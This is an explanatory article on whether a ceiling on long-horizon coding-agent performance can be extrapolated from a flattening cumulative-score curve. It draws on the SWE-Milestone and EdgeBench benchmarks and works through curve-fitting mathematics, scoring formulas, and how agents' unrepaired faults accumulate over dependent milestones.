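# Can a performance ceiling on long agent tasks be extrapolated from a saturating curve?

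## Long agent tasks and the question of a ceiling

An AI agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works on a task by itself over many steps. It reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and chooses what to do next. Researchers now test agents on tasks that last hours or days and track each agent's accumulated score over time. The score often rises quickly at first and more slowly later, so its curve flattens.

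A saturating curve may mean that the agent is slow and would finish in a longer run, or that it is near a level it will never pass, however long it runs. Some researchers try to settle which is true by fitting a curve that levels off and taking that level as the ceiling. This ceiling is an estimate about a part of the run that nobody has observed, and it is only as reliable as the assumptions behind the curve.

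Two studies supply most of the evidence. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first released as EvoClaw) gives agents a series of dependent programming jobs on one project and infers a ceiling of about 45% for the strongest agent from its accumulated score. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) lets agents work on single tasks for 12 hours or more and uses their results from the early hours to forecast the later ones.

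### Agents, harnesses and milestones

A language model alone cannot do a long task. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes a model as taking in text and putting out text, with no memory between calls and no loop, so it stops after answering one prompt. The model can output a request to run a command, but other software, called the harness, has to execute it. The harness also calls the model, feeds the results back as new text and controls when the run ends. Claude Code and Codex are well-known harnesses for programming.

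On long jobs the harness also manages memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a day of work produces far more. In the SWE-Milestone runs, for example, Claude Code replaced the older conversation with a summary each time the window was about 80% full. If the model needs something the summary left out, it has to find it again in the files.

An agent consists of a model and a harness, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating both working together. In a post on building whole applications over several hours, Anthropic describes a harness with three agents: one plans the product, one writes the code, and one clicks through the running program and reports faults. In the post's comparison, this harness cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent with the same model. A ceiling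 fitted to results from one of these set-ups therefore applies to that combination of model and harness, not to the model in general.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) includes a long task in which an agent writes an interpreter for Lua, a small programming language. An interpreter is a program that runs code written in a particular language. The agent starts with the specification of Lua 5.1 and no code, and has to write the interpreter in Java. It then has to update the interpreter to Lua 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 in turn. The instruction for the fourth step is "Make it implement Lua 5.4 instead of the release it implements now." The agent has to make this change to the code it left after the third step, including any faults.

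Some of these upgrades require changes to earlier code. Lua 5.3 introduced a separate type for whole numbers, which changed the results of some calculations. An agent that kept its arithmetic in one place during the first step can fix this with a small change, but one that scattered it through the code has to find every place. If it misses a few, the steps for 5.4 and 5.5 start from a faulty interpreter. Hidden tests check each new version, and in most of the benchmark's tasks they also check that earlier behavior still works. The agent has two to four hours per step, depending on the task, and 10 to 60 hours for a whole task.

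Each Lua version is a milestone, which is a coherent development goal in a sequence of dependent goals on the same codebase. Deng and colleagues use the term for a unit of work between a commit and a public release. Programmers save their work in commits, which may be as small as a corrected typing error, while a release can combine hundreds of commits without showing which depended on which. In one SWE-Milestone task, from a project called go-zero, the agent has to move the code from version 8 to version 9 of its database library. It must change import paths, rewrite the mechanism that times and logs each database command, and add new error handling, all without disturbing the rest of the project. The benchmark has 98 milestones taken from the history of seven real projects, with 9 to 23 in each.

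The flattening is hard to interpret because milestones depend on one another. Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, observe that in real development every new line of code becomes a dependency for future work. An agent may therefore score lower on its tenth milestone because that milestone is harder, or because its own work on the first nine left it a bad starting point, and we can't tell which from the total score.

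A long task can also have a single goal instead of being a sequence. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page describes a benchmark that gives agents up to 20 hours for one goal, such as rewriting the version-control program git in the programming language Zig. The requirements don't change during the task. Most EdgeBench tasks are more like this than like the Lua job, and the difference affects scoring.

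### How the score adds up

Suppose a grader gives partial credit, from 0 to 1, for each of the five Lua milestones, and an agent does well at first and then worse and worse. (Zeng and colleagues actually mark each step only as a pass or a fail, while Deng and colleagues give partial credit.) The numbers below are invented.

| Milestone | Score on this milestone | Cumulative score | Average score so far |
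|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Lua 5.1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 (Lua 5.2) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| 3 (Lua 5.3) | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.60 |
| 4 (Lua 5.4) | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.53 |
| 5 (Lua 5.5) | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.46 |

The cumulative score is the running total. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores on the separate milestones, the cumulative score after n of them is

Cₙ = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

and the average score is Cₙ/n. The cumulative score rises in every row of the table while the average falls in every row after the first. Both columns describe the same run. An optimist can report that the agent keeps adding to its score, a pessimist can report that its performance is sinking, and neither has made an error. The average falls whenever a new milestone earns less than the average before it. The cumulative score can never fall at all, as long as no milestone earns less than zero.

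The second column of the table gives the marginal score, which is the score on the newest milestone. It is the amount by which the total grows, Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁, and so it is the slope of the cumulative curve at that point. The curve levels off as the marginal score shrinks towards zero, so forecasting a ceiling means forecasting how fast that score will shrink. If the agent in the table kept earning 0.2 on every further milestone, its total would grow without limit.

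Percentages can also mislead. Suppose the cumulative score is divided by the five points available in the whole project. After two milestones the result is 1.4/5, or 28%, although the agent's average on the work it has attempted is 70%. The two percentages are equal only at the last milestone, where both are 46%. The main score in SWE-Milestone is an average over all the milestones, so it helps to check the denominator of any percentage on a curve of this kind.

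A cumulative score also keeps points for work that may no longer function. If the agent breaks its interpreter's basic arithmetic during the fifth milestone, the damage can lower the fifth score, but the 0.8 from the first milestone stays in the total. The total therefore does not measure the condition of the final code, which is what someone who wanted to use the interpreter would mainly care about.

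For a single task with a fixed goal, there is nothing to add up, so researchers track the best-so-far score instead. The agent repeatedly submits a version, gets a score and revises the work. The best-so-far score at time t is the highest score any version has reached up to t. If five successive versions score 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the best-so-far score runs 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6. Like the cumulative score, it can never fall, in this case because a lower-scoring version leaves the highest score unchanged.

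EdgeBench uses best-so-far scores throughout. The agent works in a sealed environment and sends its results to a separate judge, which holds the hidden tests. The testing software also takes snapshots of the work at fixed intervals and scores them without showing the agent the results, so that the researchers can see progress between submissions. The ByteDance Seed researchers acknowledge that, with enough independent tries, the best score will gradually rise through luck, even if the agent learns nothing from one try to the next.

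The two kinds of curve can look alike, but only a best-so-far score is guaranteed to have a limit. It never falls and cannot exceed full marks, so it must settle towards some level, and the open question is where that level lies. A cumulative score over an open-ended supply of milestones may keep rising, because each milestone adds points, so anyone who infers a ceiling from such a curve has to argue that one exists.

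### What "longer" can mean

At least three different experiments could test whether an agent would succeed if it ran for longer, and each has a different quantity on the horizontal axis of its graph.

A longer task can mean one with more milestones in sequence, as in SWE-Milestone. The horizontal axis then counts milestones, each of which adds new requirements and new points to earn. Because the axis doesn't measure time, an agent that completes ten milestones in an afternoon and one that takes all night have curves of the same width.

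It can also mean more time on the same task. The axis then measures hours, and the goal and maximum score stay fixed. In one EdgeBench task, the agent has to use the original detector data to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational wave detected, and the requirements are the same in the eleventh hour as in the first. More time gives the agent more chances to fix and refine its work, whereas more milestones give it more to do and more that it can break.

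Agents do not always use all the hours they are allowed. Zeng and colleagues found that agents which failed a step had usually stopped long before their time ran out, and they conclude that they cannot tell from their runs whether more time would have helped. A higher limit makes no difference to an agent that has already declared itself finished, so testing the effect of more hours requires a harness that keeps the agent working.

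"Give it time" can also mean waiting for a newer model. On a graph of performance against release date, the length of the run stays fixed and the agent changes from one point to the next. ByteDance Seed drew a graph of this kind as well. They gave models released since September 2025 two hours on each of the same 18 tasks and plotted each model's improvement against its release date. Each point represents whole runs by one agent, whereas a point on an hourly curve represents a moment within a run. The line can therefore rise across release dates even if every agent levels off within its own run.

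A ceiling along one axis therefore does not carry over to another. Suppose the imaginary Lua agent does level off over successive milestones. It might still have done much better with six hours per milestone instead of two. A curve over milestones that all have the same time limit contains no information about the effect of more time, or about how next year's model would perform.

In *EvoClaw*, Deng and Chen ask whether a strong agent could finish a whole project if it had "enough iterations", and they answer no. An iteration could be a further milestone or another pass over code the agent has already written, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. A manager with an unfinished project would probably mean the second, but the curve behind Deng and Chen's answer counts milestones.

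A reliable estimate of the ceiling would help people decide whether to buy more running time, which can now be expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports coding-agent bills of up to $23,000 a day for top researchers at OpenAI. A reliable estimate would also help forecast what agents can do unattended, because after twelve hours an agent that needs three days to finish a project can look much the same as one that will never finish it.

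## Saturating curves and what their limits mean

Deng and colleagues describe the cumulative score in SWE-Milestone with the curve

y = a(1 − e^(−bx))

Here x is progress through the milestones, y is the cumulative score and e is the constant, about 2.718. Fitting the curve means choosing the numbers a and b. As x grows, e^(−bx) shrinks towards zero and y rises towards a, so a is the ceiling.

The slope of this curve is ab·e^(−bx). At x = 0 the slope is ab, the initial rate at which the agent earns points. Each further unit of x multiplies that rate by e^(−b), so the curve is almost a straight line when b is small and flattens early when b is large.

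The invented Lua scores from the previous section fit this curve with a = 2.82 and b = 0.34. The initial rate is 0.96 points per milestone, and e^(−b) is 0.71, so each milestone adds about 71% as many points as the one before. The agent had 2.3 points after five versions of Lua. According to the curve, it would gain only about half a point more, no matter how many further versions it worked through.

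The size of b depends on the unit of x. Deng and colleagues print e^(−b) beside each agent's curve. They call it "retain" and define it as the share of efficiency left after each observation window. One unit of x is therefore the whole observed stretch of milestones. A retain value of 0.5 would mean that the agent's rate halves over that entire stretch, a much slower decline than halving at every milestone.

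### Where the exponential curve comes from

The curve follows from the assumption that the marginal score is proportional to the distance still to go. If the ceiling is a and the score so far is y, that distance is a − y, and

dy/dx = b(a − y)

The distance g = a − y falls as fast as y rises, so dg/dx = −dy/dx = −bg. A quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own size decays exponentially. The agent starts with no points, so g starts at a, which gives g = a·e^(−bx). Subtracting g from a gives the curve, y = a(1 − e^(−bx)).

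This derivation assumes a ceiling from the start, because its equation describes an agent gradually using up a fixed supply of points. Fitting the curve to data estimates the size of that supply but cannot establish that a fixed supply exists.

Software testers use the same equation for the number of faults found in a program. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) describes the Goel-Okumoto model, in which the number of new failures in a short period is proportional to the number of faults still undetected, and the expected total number of failures is finite however long testing continues. A finite total is a reasonable assumption for a finished program, which contains a fixed number of faults, but less obviously so for an agent working through a stream of milestones. Deng and colleagues expect the agent to eventually stop gaining points because regressions pile up in the code.

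Quite different processes can produce the same curve shape. If a task is either passed or failed and each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *EdgeBench* points out that this is an exponential curve with a ceiling of 1, so luck alone can produce the shape. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives an exponential from a learner that meets K equally common situations at random and masters each one the first time it appears. The curve shows the share of situations the learner can handle. Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve does not reveal how the learner works internally. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence that the marginal score depends on the distance to a ceiling.

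### Other curves that level off

The hyperbola is

y = ax/(k + x)

The hyperbola's ceiling is also a, and k is the value of x at which the score reaches half the ceiling. The hyperbola slows down more sharply than the exponential because its slope is proportional to the square of the remaining distance to the ceiling. When 10% of that distance is left, the hyperbola is rising at 1% of its initial rate, compared with 10% for the exponential.

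The Weibull curve adds a third parameter to the exponential:

y = a(1 − e^(−(x/λ)^β))

The scale λ is the point at which the curve has covered 63% of the distance to its ceiling, and β controls the shape. With β = 1 this is the exponential curve again, with b = 1/λ. When β is below 1, the curve starts faster and has a longer, slower tail, and when β is above 1, it is S-shaped, with a slow start. The curve's slope depends on the remaining distance to the ceiling and on how long the run has lasted. *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022) shows that a learner whose rate depends only on the remaining gap approaches its limit exponentially, but if the rate also depends on time, the approach can follow a much slower power law.

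EdgeBench uses the log-sigmoid:

S(t) = S_max/(1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half of it, and β sets how steeply the score rises on a logarithmic time axis. Equal distances on that axis represent equal ratios, so the step from one hour to two is as wide as the step from six to twelve. ByteDance Seed derive the formula from a model in which points already earned help unlock the rest. If β is 1, multiplying the top and bottom by t turns the log-sigmoid into the hyperbola, with k = t_mid.

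### Curves that flatten without a ceiling

A curve can keep flattening and still eventually exceed any fixed score. The power law y = cx^p does this when p is between 0 and 1. With p = 0.5, the score doubles each time x quadruples. The logarithmic curve y = a + b ln x flattens even more. Here a is only the score at x = 1, and each doubling of x adds about 0.69b.

Both curves are sub-linear, meaning they grow more slowly than a straight line, but a sub-linear curve can still grow without bound. An agent whose score follows either curve earns less with each successive milestone. Its graph may appear to level off, although the score will eventually exceed any fixed total.

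In research on software faults, whether a curve has a ceiling depends on which assumption the researcher chooses. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) classes a logarithmic curve and a power law as "infinite" models. These assume that repairing one fault can introduce another, so the total number of faults has no limit. The exponential and Weibull curves assume a finite total. A researcher who fits only finite models will therefore get a ceiling whatever the data.

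EdgeBench objects to the logarithmic curve partly because it cannot level off, while scores on many of the benchmark's tasks do. The objection is fair for best-so-far scores but does not apply to a cumulative score over an open-ended series of milestones.

### The marginal-score test

For any of these curves, the cumulative score has a ceiling only if the future marginal scores shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Marginal scores can shrink to zero and still add up without limit.

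Three imaginary agents each earn 0.8 points on the first milestone. Agent A's marginal score then falls by 30% at every milestone. Agent B earns 0.8/n on milestone n, so 0.4 on the second and 0.27 on the third. Agent C earns 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.7^(n−1) on milestone n, so its marginal score falls roughly as A's does, but towards 0.05 instead of zero.

| Cumulative score after | Agent A (exponential decay) | Agent B (decay like 1/x) | Agent C (decay to a floor) |
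|---|---|---|---|
| 5 milestones | 2.22 | 1.83 | 2.33 |
| 10 milestones | 2.59 | 2.34 | 2.93 |
| 100 milestones | 2.67 | 4.15 | 7.50 |
| 1,000 milestones | 2.67 | 5.99 | 52.50 |

Agent A has a ceiling. Its scores form a geometric series, whose sum is 0.8/(1 − 0.7), or 2.67 points.

Agent B has no ceiling, although its marginal score goes to zero. Milestones 3 and 4 each earn at least 0.2 points, for a total of at least 0.4. Milestones 5 to 8 each earn at least 0.1 and milestones 9 to 16 at least 0.05, so each of these groups also adds at least 0.4. Every further doubling of the number of milestones adds at least another 0.4 points, so the total score has no upper limit. Agent B is behind Agent A after ten milestones but far ahead after a hundred. Even without a ceiling, its progress is extremely slow, and it would need roughly 150,000 milestones to collect ten points.

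Agent C has no ceiling because it always earns at least 0.05 points per milestone, so its total score grows without limit. After ten milestones, its marginal score is close to that floor, and its graph is nearly a straight line with a gentle slope. Real scores fluctuate between milestones, so a floor of 0.05 would be hard to tell from zero.

Agent B is near the border between curves that have a ceiling and curves that don't. If the marginal score, which is the slope of the curve, eventually falls like 1/x^q, the total is finite only when q is greater than 1. The hyperbola's slope falls like 1/x², so it has a ceiling. The log-sigmoid's slope falls like 1/t^(1+β), so it also has a ceiling, though its exponent is barely above 1 when β is small. The logarithmic curve's slope falls like 1/x and the power law's like 1/x^(1−p), so neither has a ceiling. Whether the total is finite depends on milestones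 the agent has not yet attempted, so observed scores cannot settle the question without an assumption about how the decline continues.

### Fitting a curve by least squares

Researchers usually choose the parameters by least squares. For each data point they take the residual, which is the observed score minus the score the curve gives at that x. They square the residuals, add them up, and look for the parameters that make the sum as small as possible:

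S = Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Squaring stops positive and negative misses from cancelling, and makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The Lua totals are 0.8, 1.4, 1.8, 2.1 and 2.3. A first guess of a = 3 and b = 0.3 gives 0.78, 1.35, 1.78, 2.10 and 2.33, and the squared misses add up to 0.0040. With a = 2.82 and b = 0.34 the sum falls to 0.0003, and no other pair does noticeably better. A hyperbola fitted to the same totals misses them by only about 0.02 points on average, but its ceiling is 4.2 instead of 2.82.

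Curves like these usually have no formula that gives the best parameters directly, so the software starts from a guess and improves it in steps. A bad starting guess can produce a bad fit. Huang and He (2024), in *Nonlinear Regression Analysis*, simulated 100 data points from a hyperbola with a true ceiling of 100. Starting from a guess of 50 for the ceiling and 0.1 for the half-way constant, least squares estimated the ceiling at 102.5. Starting from 10 and 3, it estimated the ceiling at 81.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 73.9 to 89.6, and gave a negative half-way constant.

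The good start also produced an interval, 102.4 to 102.7, that does not contain the true value. The simulated errors were always positive, but least squares assumes that errors average zero, so the whole fitted curve was slightly too high. A narrow interval around a ceiling is reliable only if the assumptions about the errors hold.

Cumulative scores also violate the assumption that errors in different data points are independent. If an agent gets lucky and earns an extra 0.1 on its second milestone, every later total is also 0.1 higher. Five cumulative totals therefore provide less information than five independent measurements would, and standard confidence intervals do not account for this.

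A small sum of squared errors shows that a curve passes close to the points it was fitted to. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of training curves for AI models, distinguishes the curve that fits best from the curve that predicts best, and notes that researchers have mostly chosen their formulas ad hoc. A ceiling is a prediction, so the relevant test is how well the curve predicts.

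### How long until the score reaches a target

Once a curve has its parameters, one can ask at what x it reaches a target score T. For the exponential, set y equal to T:

T = a(1 − e^(−bx))

Rearranging gives e^(−bx) = (a − T)/a, and taking logarithms gives

x = (1/b) ln(a/(a − T))

With the Lua values, the curve reaches 2.5 points at 6.4 milestones and 2.8 points at 14.6. As T gets closer to the ceiling, a − T approaches zero and x grows without limit. If T is above the ceiling, a − T is negative, and no real x satisfies the formula because it contains the logarithm of a negative number. The curve never reaches the target, so the time to the target is infinite. For the imaginary Lua agent, this is true of 3 points and any higher score.

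The same steps work for the other bounded curves. For the hyperbola, T(k + x) = ax, so

x = kT/(a − T)

For the Weibull curve, (x/λ)^β = ln(a/(a − T)), so

x = λ[ln(a/(a − T))]^(1/β)

For the log-sigmoid, (t_mid/t)^β = (S_max − T)/T, so

t = t_mid[T/(S_max − T)]^(1/β)

Each formula contains the gap between the ceiling and the target, and gives an infinite time when the two are equal. For a target above the ceiling, the hyperbola's formula gives a negative time, which a careless user might mistake for a valid answer.

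The choice of curve matters a lot for targets below the ceiling. Suppose four agents have the same ceiling and each reaches half of it after two hours.

| Curve | Time to 90% of the ceiling | Time to 99% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6.6 hours | 13 hours |
| Weibull, β = 0.5 | 22 hours | 88 hours |
| Hyperbola | 18 hours | 198 hours |
| Log-sigmoid, β = 0.5 | 162 hours | over 2 years |

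An unbounded curve reaches every target T at some finite x, though that x may be far too large to be useful in practice. The power law reaches T at x = (T/c)^(1/p), and the logarithmic curve reaches it at x = e^((T − a)/b).

Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, fitted both kinds of curve to the training of a small language model. They measured how many steps ahead the model could search for the next step of a proof without writing down its reasoning, and plotted this against the computing power spent on training, in units of a million billion operations. Their Weibull curve has a ceiling of 324 steps, and their power law is 1.03 × C^0.39, where C is the computing power in those units. The Weibull curve reaches 256 steps at about 1.7 million units and the power law at about 1.4 million. The power law reaches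 400 steps at about 4.4 million units, but the Weibull curve never does. The Weibull curve fitted the data more closely, with a typical error of 2.2 steps against 6.1.

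## The SWE-Milestone experiment and its 45% ceiling

Deng, Chen and their colleagues ran 12 language models in four harnesses on SWE-Milestone's 98 milestones. They wanted to know whether agents that can complete each milestone separately can also complete them in sequence, building on their own earlier work. The benchmark's seven projects range from ripgrep, a text-search tool with 48,000 lines of code, to the web version of Element, a chat application with 476,000.

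### From project history to a queue of jobs

The milestones come from DeepCommit, a pipeline of AI agents that takes a project's commits between two releases, works out which depend on which, and groups related ones. Programmers don't always save their work in logical order, so DeepCommit also rearranges the commits. Every milestone then has correct starting and finished versions of the code. Across the seven projects, DeepCommit found 109 dependencies between milestones.

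The agent gets a written specification of what the software must do, about 1,350 words long on average, but never receives the original programmers' changes. A language model drafts the specification from those changes, and human reviewers remove hints about the solution and add missing requirements. The researchers estimate that a human developer would need one to three days for a typical milestone.

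In continuous evaluation, the agent works through a whole project in one session. Each milestone appears in the queue once the agent has finished its prerequisites. When the agent considers a milestone done, it tags its code, and the testing software runs the tests on a copy of that code. The agent can repair old damage while it works on later milestones, but it can't resubmit an earlier one for more points.

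Independent evaluation is the control. It uses the same specifications and tests, but the agent starts each milestone from the correct code, so its work on one milestone cannot affect the next.

### Scoring a milestone

The score depends on two groups of tests. An average milestone has 17 tests of new behavior, which fail on the starting version and should pass on the finished one. It also has 6,218 tests of existing behavior, which pass at the start and should still pass at the end.

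Recall is the share of the new behavior that the agent delivers:

recall = new tests fixed / new tests required

Precision falls when the agent breaks things:

precision = (new tests fixed + 1) / (new tests fixed + old tests broken + 1)

The added 1 avoids a division by zero when the agent changes nothing. The milestone's score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

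A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. Suppose a milestone requires 10 new tests and the agent fixes 8 of them but breaks 4 old ones. Its recall is 0.80, its precision is 0.69 and its score is 0.74. If it breaks 40 old tests instead, precision drops to 0.18 and the score to 0.30, although the agent delivered the same new features.

Old tests far outnumber new ones, so breaking a small share of them can largely determine the score. An agent that passes all 17 new tests on an average milestone but breaks 62 (1%) of the old ones scores 0.37, about the average for the best agents in the experiment. Code can therefore pass nearly all its tests and still score low.

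The researchers average the milestone scores within each project and then average the seven project scores. They also report a stricter measure, the resolve rate, which is the share of milestones on which every new and old test passes.

### What the agents scored

The strongest agents scored above 80% on separate milestones, but the best result in continuous evaluation was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenHands, an open-source harness that works with models from different companies. The same model scored 36.29% in Claude Code. The table shows seven of the 15 combinations of model and harness.

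| Model and harness | Score | Precision | Recall | Resolve rate | Hours per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenHands | 38.0% | 37.3% | 55.2% | 8.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 36.3% | 37.8% | 56.3% | 11.6% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 29.6% | 29.6% | 47.6% | 5.9% | 4.4 |
| GPT 5.3-Codex, Codex | 28.9% | 27.8% | 49.7% | 9.6% | 8.2 |
| GPT 5.3-Codex, OpenHands | 26.5% | 25.0% | 37.3% | 12.5% | 18.8 |
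| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 24.3% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 3.7 |
| GPT 5.2-Codex, Codex | 13.5% | 12.7% | 26.7% | 4.8% | 3.6 |

All of these models date from early 2026 or before, so any ceiling inferred from their scores describes that generation.

Gemini 3 Pro had the best resolve rate, 13.37%, although its score was far below Claude Opus 4.6's. This rate is a share of milestones, although Deng and Chen, in the summary for general readers on their conference page, describe it as the share of projects fully completed. Agents mostly resolved early milestones with few dependencies.

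SWE-Milestone computes the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each milestone and then averages the results, so the score can't be calculated from the precision and recall columns. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scores 36%, but the harmonic mean of its precision and recall in those columns (37.8% and 56.3%) is 45%. The score is lower because a milestone with high recall and almost no precision scores close to zero. The match between this 45% and the 45% ceiling is presumably a coincidence.

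Agents that ran longer did not consistently score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code took 2.7 hours per project, or about 12 minutes per milestone. OpenHands was configured to allow up to 3,000 iterations per milestone and to resume automatically when a session ended. With Claude Opus 4.6, it ran almost three times as long as Claude Code and scored 1.7 points higher. With GPT 5.3-Codex, it ran more than twice as long as Codex and scored 2.4 points lower. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of time because the harness also changed, but they give no sign that more hours alone would have brought the scores near 80%.

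### Fitting the curve

The researchers repeatedly fit the exponential curve from the previous section, y = a(1 − e^(−bx)), to each agent's cumulative score. The first fit uses only the early milestones, and each later fit adds more until the last one uses the full sequence. They extend each curve past the last milestone used to fit it.

For example, the curve fitted to the imaginary Lua agent's first three totals has a ceiling of 2.86 points. The ceiling is 2.85 when the curve is fitted to four totals and 2.82 when it is fitted to all five. The estimate hardly changes, which suggests that the early scores already followed the same pattern as the later ones. If the estimated ceiling had risen with every added milestone, the agent would have been slowing down less than the formula assumes.

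The researchers conclude that every model has a clear ceiling and that refitting confirms the ceilings persist beyond the observed window. Refitting can check an early forecast against later milestones within the window, but it can't confirm that a ceiling persists past the last milestone, because there are no scores there.

The researchers print the agent's initial rate, ab, and its retain value, e^(−b), beside each curve. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher initial rate, so it started faster, while GPT 5.3-Codex had a higher retain value, so it slowed down less. The two numbers together determine the ceiling, a. The negative natural logarithm of the retain value is b, and dividing the initial rate by b gives a.

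The researchers don't state how they scale the cumulative score, although the meaning of a percentage ceiling depends on it. They probably divide the running total by all the points available in the window, so that the curve ends at the agent's overall score. A running average is unlikely because it would fall as the agents do worse, and these curves rise. The researchers also don't explain how they combine projects with 9 and 23 milestones into one curve, and they publish no fit errors or confidence intervals for the ceilings.

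### What a 45% ceiling predicts

The 45% figure comes from a guest post on the OpenHands blog, in which Deng and Chen extrapolate the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model, and find that it levels off at roughly that level. They conclude from this that more iterations would not finish the project. They don't name the harness used for the curve, but Claude Code is the more likely one, since their detailed analyses mostly pair each model with its own company's harness.

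The approximate curve is easy to reconstruct. Suppose it passes through 36.3% at the end of the window, where x = 1, and has a ceiling of 45%. Then

36.3 = 45(1 − e^(−b))

so e^(−b) is 0.19 and b is about 1.64. This is an illustration and not the researchers' own fit, but it implies numbers that anyone can compare with theirs: a retain value of about 0.19 and an initial rate of about 0.74.

An initial rate of 0.74 means that the agent earns about 74% of the available points on its first milestones. This is close to the scores of over 80% in independent evaluation, as expected, because the agent has not yet had a chance to damage the code. By the end of the window, the rate has fallen to 14%.

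The same curve gives a forecast for an agent that continues through further windows, each with as many milestones as the first. The second and third columns show percentages of the points available in the first window.

| After window | Cumulative score | Added in this window | Average over all milestones so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 36.3 points | 36.3% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 7.0 points | 21.7% |
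| 3 | 44.7% | 1.4 points | 14.9% |
| 4 | 44.9% | 0.3 points | 11.2% |

On this reading, the 45% ceiling means that the agent would earn only about nine more points in total over an endless series of further milestones, even though each new window offers a hundred. Its average grade on the whole project therefore keeps falling instead of approaching 45%.

If the curve is for OpenHands instead, it ends at 38.0%, b is about 1.86, and the second window adds about 6 points instead of 7.

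To test the forecast for the second window, someone could take the next releases of the same projects, extract as many new milestones as before, and let the agent continue from the code it left behind. If the exponential curve is right, the agent should average about 7% on the new milestones. If it kept earning points at the rate it had reached by the end of the first window, it would average about 14%. With only seven projects, these results might be hard to tell apart. After a third window the gap would be much wider, with a total gain of about 8 points on the exponential curve and about 29 at the steady rate.

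Such a test looks feasible. DeepCommit can handle a stretch of history with up to about 30,000 changed lines of code. Six of the seven current stretches have fewer than 8,000, so those six could be doubled. According to EvoClaw's *Evaluate AI on Continuous Tasks*, the testing software is open source, can run other ordered sequences of tasks, and reports results for each milestone.

### Evidence that the slowdown is real

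Even if the exact figure is uncertain, the researchers have good evidence that the agents slow down because of what happens to their code.

Independent evaluation provides evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that later milestones are harder. When agents start every milestone from correct code, their cumulative score rises in nearly a straight line, so late milestones earn about as much as early ones. In continuous evaluation the curve flattens, and the gap between the two widens throughout the project. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% independently and 21.1% continuously. On Element, the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash scored higher in independent evaluation than any model did in continuous evaluation.

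The high independent scores partly reflect how reviewers prepared the specifications, not just the agents' skill. The reviewers had a strong agent try each milestone separately, looked at the tests it failed, and added whatever information was missing. They repeated this until leading models scored 80% to 90%. This is still a reasonable way to build a control, because it ensures that a competent agent with correct code can do the work.

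A second difference between the two evaluations is harder to dismiss. In continuous evaluation, an agent inherits its own faulty code and works in one long session, with summaries replacing its older memories. Either could lower its score. The researchers examined Claude Code's memory on the Element project and found that it filled and emptied at regular intervals, with the agent rereading files after each summary, but did not break down as the session went on. A more direct test would give the half-finished code to a fresh agent. If the fresh agent did just as badly, the cause would be the code rather than the long session.

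#### New features keep coming while old ones break

The score combines recall and precision. Cumulative recall rises almost in a straight line, especially for the strongest models, so agents deliver nearly as much new behavior late in a project as early on. Cumulative precision, however, flattens for every model. Deng and Chen conclude that agents remain fairly good at adding features but break existing ones faster than they repair them.

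This evidence also makes it less likely that the slowdown comes from the agent losing track of its work in a long session. If it did, the agent should get worse at new features too, and there is little sign of that in recall.

An unrepaired fault probably also lowers an agent's score on more than one milestone. A test counts as broken if it passes on the milestone's starting version and fails on the agent's code. The benchmark's design suggests that the starting version is the correct one from the project's history. If so, a fault that the agent introduces in the second milestone and never repairs lowers its precision on every later milestone whose tests cover it, so the agent could score badly on those milestones without adding any new faults.

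#### How one fault spreads

The researchers traced this process for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. Whenever a test went from passing to failing, they followed it through the later milestones until the agent repaired the fault or the project ended. They call each history an error chain. At each milestone they recorded whether the test was failing because of a new fault, an unrelated change elsewhere, or a fault inherited from a milestone that this one depended on. They also recorded tests that did not run and tests that the agent had repaired.

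New faults make up more of the failures early in a project, while inherited faults and tests that don't run increasingly dominate later. The agent repairs some of its mistakes, but not enough to stop the total from growing.

To find out how the faults began, the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare the agent's changes with the original programmers' changes and the specification. It attributed about 57% of all events in the error chains to logic errors, where the agent worked on the right part of the code but wrote it incorrectly. The rest began with something the agent left out or with an unnecessary change that broke something else. These shares depend on the judgment of one model from the same family as the agent, but the researchers measured the spread of failures from test results.

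Agents also have to do more work as the damage grows. In the first half of a project, after an initial period of exploration, they typically needed about 17% fewer steps per milestone than in independent evaluation, because they already knew the code. Late in the project they needed more steps. Near the end, some agents kept rewriting the same files, while others gave up early. Agents ran tests more often until about 70% to 80% of the way through the project, then less often.

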